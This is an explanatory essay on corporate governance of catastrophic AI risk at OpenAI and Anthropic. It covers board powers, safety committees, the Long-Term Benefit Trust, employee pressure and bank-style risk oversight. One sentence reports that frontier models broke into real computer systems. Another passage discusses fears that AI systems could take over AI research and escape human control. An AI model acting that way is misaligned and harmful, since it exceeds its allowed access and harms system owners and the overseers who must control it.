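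The staff reversed the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion looked doubtful without Altman. He returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

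Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But the board could not really have destroyed it, because the staff and their knowledge would have moved to Microsoft, whose directors had no special duty to humanity.

An independent review blamed the crisis at OpenAI on a breakdown in trust, not on concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, also said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner's complaint suggests that the two causes overlap, because directors who cannot trust what managers tell them about safety cannot know whether the company is keeping to a limit.

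OpenAI had no published risk limit when its board fired Altman, so the crisis is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a company crossed one. The first version of its Preparedness Framework came out a month later. If the board could have said that the estimated risk was 1 in 5,000 and the limit was 1 in 50,000, it might have kept more of the staff on its side. But it might have faced the same revolt anyway, because Microsoft's offer to hire the staff did not depend on the board's reasons.

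### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September.

The committee gained real power through a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the company. Under the memorandum, the committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can require safety measures up to halting a release. It can do so even when the model meets the thresholds in the company's written policy.

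Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule a chief executive who sits with its members on the foundation's board. The foundation's and the company's boards also overlap heavily. Before September 2026, nine people sat on both, and only the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's.

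The foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, the foundation's shares would be worth $260 billion, and a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation $26 billion. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's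 safety practices in particular.

Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. The 4% is 400 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year used earlier as an example of what society might accept. Few companies have a director who has published such an estimate, but the committee has not said how much risk it would accept.

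The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but the danger Christiano describes could arise inside the company before it releases anything. He fears that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. One reader of his statement replied that most of the risk comes from training and internal use. The committee might be able to restrict both by requiring "mitigation measures", but the memorandum names no measure stronger than halting a release. To stop a training run against management's wishes, the foundation might have to replace the company's directors. That would be a confrontation much like the one in 2023, at a company worth perhaps ten times as much.

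Christiano has one vote on the foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. He can still press for evidence, and he can resign and say why. The committee can also now delay a model without dismissing anybody, and a delay is far less likely to set off a revolt than removing a popular chief executive.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and a special share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence a release mainly through the directors they pick.

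Another special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share has no economic rights and that issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. It lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

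Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders to force a release, and the founders cannot elect a majority of the board on their own. Here is how the two companies compare:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four, and the founders control the vote on three |
| Who normally approves a release | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
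| Who else can stop one | The foundation's safety committee | The board, through its general authority over management |
| Overseers' financial interest | The foundation owns 26% | Trustees have none |

The third row is vaguer for Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

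Anthropic needs the trustees' approval for a Risk Report only when the report relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument. The trustees, who hold no shares, therefore have a veto where commercial pressure is probably strongest, but not when Anthropic judges the risk acceptable in absolute terms.

The Trust has also had less control in practice than its formal powers suggest. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, two months after the company had dropped its general promise to pause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's directors resigned in May and that the seat was still empty on 7 October. The Trust had therefore chosen only three of the six remaining directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties.

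It is also unclear how well the Trust would hold up in a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The prospectus later disclosed some of those terms. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if employees, who have their own class of voting shares, join them. Anthropic's employees would then have a formal way to help overrule the Trust, in addition to the threat of leaving that OpenAI's employees used to overturn their board.

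The trustees are mostly not AI specialists. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be hard to intimidate, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

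### A resignation in September

In 2023 OpenAI's employees acted together to bring back their chief executive. In 2026 some employees began to oppose their companies' direction. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

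Coxon said people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two current employees supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

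Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, but it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". That statement doesn't address Coxon's argument that the race determines how far the company can prioritize safety.

Collective pressure from employees seems to have had more effect than one researcher's resignation, which does not stop a training run. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns, after their models had broken into real computer systems. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents.

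Employees can therefore strengthen a limit as well as undo one. Their power depends on how many agree and whether they have somewhere else to go. In 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI agreed, and Microsoft was offering jobs. A researcher who leaves because every developer is racing has no similar alternative at the frontier.

### Why directors may not use their powers

Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the board could cut that to 0.5% by withholding the model for more work. The directors think there is a 70% chance that staff and investors would force them out, and that their replacements would be less careful, raising the risk to 1.2%. If they act, the expected risk is

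0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 1.2% = 0.99%

By blocking the release, the directors would risk their positions and the company's stability for almost no gain in safety, so they might sensibly let it go ahead. If the chance of a successful revolt were only 30%, the expected risk would fall to 0.71%, and blocking the release would be well worth it. A board can lower the chance of a successful revolt before a crisis by adopting a clear limit, explaining it to staff and making smaller interventions routine.

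Investors can apply pressure without votes, as Microsoft did. Anthropic's founders are safe from a shareholder vote, but the company still needs capital for its computing commitments, and many of its employees hold shares that now have a daily price. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. However, investors who think a pause would be costly may not want that authority to survive.

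A separate problem is that directors learn about risk mostly from the managers they oversee. OpenAI's board had to rely on a memo that one executive had compiled largely from another's material. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report was worded more confidently than the private one. Managers who never lie will still give the board a misleading picture if they choose the more reassuring of two reasonable estimates each time.

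Former employees could be a useful alternative source, but until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. In the discussion under his statement, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement when he left and had not spoken about it publicly before.

Finally, a company can rewrite its own limit. Anthropic's early promise to pause lasted until the company expected pausing to be costly. The board then approved a new policy, so no one had to break the old one. OpenAI's safety committee has somewhat better protection, because the foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. This makes a quiet change difficult, but it doesn't give the attorney general a veto.

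### Risk committees, risk officers and auditors

Banks have faced the same problems for decades, and they usually divide risk management among three groups. The people who run the business manage its risks. A chief risk officer, independent of lending and trading, monitors those risks and can go directly to a risk committee of the board. Internal auditors, who report to the board rather than the managers they inspect, check whether both groups are doing their jobs. Under the Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles, internal auditors should also check whether a bank identifies breaches of its risk limits and reports them properly.

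AI developers have parts of this system. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee and an internal advisory group. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest of these roles to a chief risk officer, but it has not been as independent as a bank supervisor would expect. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Leading research meant he understood the models, but he would also have to judge whether his own programme was too dangerous, and as a founder he shares control of the 50.1% vote. Anthropic has also used an exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela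 Amodei, on its board nominations committee, which Nasdaq normally expects to be independent.

Companies disclose much less about internal audit. METR and the other outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports look at particular reports, whereas an internal auditor could check all year whether filters were running, staff had completed the required tests, and warnings had reached the board. Anthropic's contractor chats without biological filters are the kind of lapse a routine audit should catch early.

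An auditor might also have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. The directors could have asked the auditor, who would have had full access to the records, whether the company had followed its safety procedures, instead of having to build a case in secret from other people's messages. Staff might have found an auditor's report more persuasive than a one-sentence statement.

A board, auditors and a risk function may not be enough to enforce a limit. The bank HBOS had all three and still needed rescuing. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that HBOS had dismissed him after he warned that it was growing too fast, although the bank denied this. These safeguards work best when a regulator can ask the risk officer what management ignored. Auditors also need something definite to check, such as whether a company withheld a model after its risk estimate passed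 1 in 50,000.

### Can a board replace a government?

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued after the OpenAI crisis that even the most creative corporate governance could not be a long-term substitute for public control of catastrophic risk. In his article, which Board Agenda summarized in December 2023, he wrote that good governance might help during a transition, but that governments would eventually have to take over.

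Part of Tallarita's reasoning concerns what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of the profit motive to wear down a company's social purpose. He said nobody had yet designed a company that reliably prevents it. He also argued that independence is not enough, because directors with no shares in a company may have no reason to approve a reckless release but still need a reason to fight one, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. Anthropic's Trust is independent, but its governing agreement was unpublished before the listing, so outsiders had little way to judge how well the trustees were doing their job.

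Tallarita also wanted boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who do not see AI's risks the way its developers do. He thought OpenAI's old board might have had too many AI experts and its new one too many conventional business people. This advice can be hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Christiano is an expert who once worked at OpenAI, and he has been blunter about the danger than most outsiders. Anthropic's trustees are more distant from the technology and may find it harder to challenge technical claims. A board probably needs both experts and outsiders, along with its own researchers to check what management says.

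The events since 2023 mostly support Tallarita. Even a perfectly obedient company controls only its own models, and no board can stop its staff from joining a less careful rival. A public limit on every developer would remove much of the pressure, since employees could not escape it by moving to Microsoft, nor investors by funding another company. But Tallarita also thinks a board would be too late to "pull the plug" on an uncontrollable AI system. The same reasoning applies to governments, so public control would have to start well before a system became uncontrollable.

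Company structures matter while that control is missing, and they may still matter once it exists. Officials cannot watch every training run, so they need someone inside the company with the access and authority to act. OpenAI's safety committee is an early example of how officials and insiders can work together. Its power to halt a release is part of a signed agreement with a state attorney general, which makes it harder to abandon than a policy the company wrote for itself. An attorney general negotiating the next agreement could ask for the right to approve changes, extend the committee's power to training and internal use, and require the company to state how much risk it will accept.
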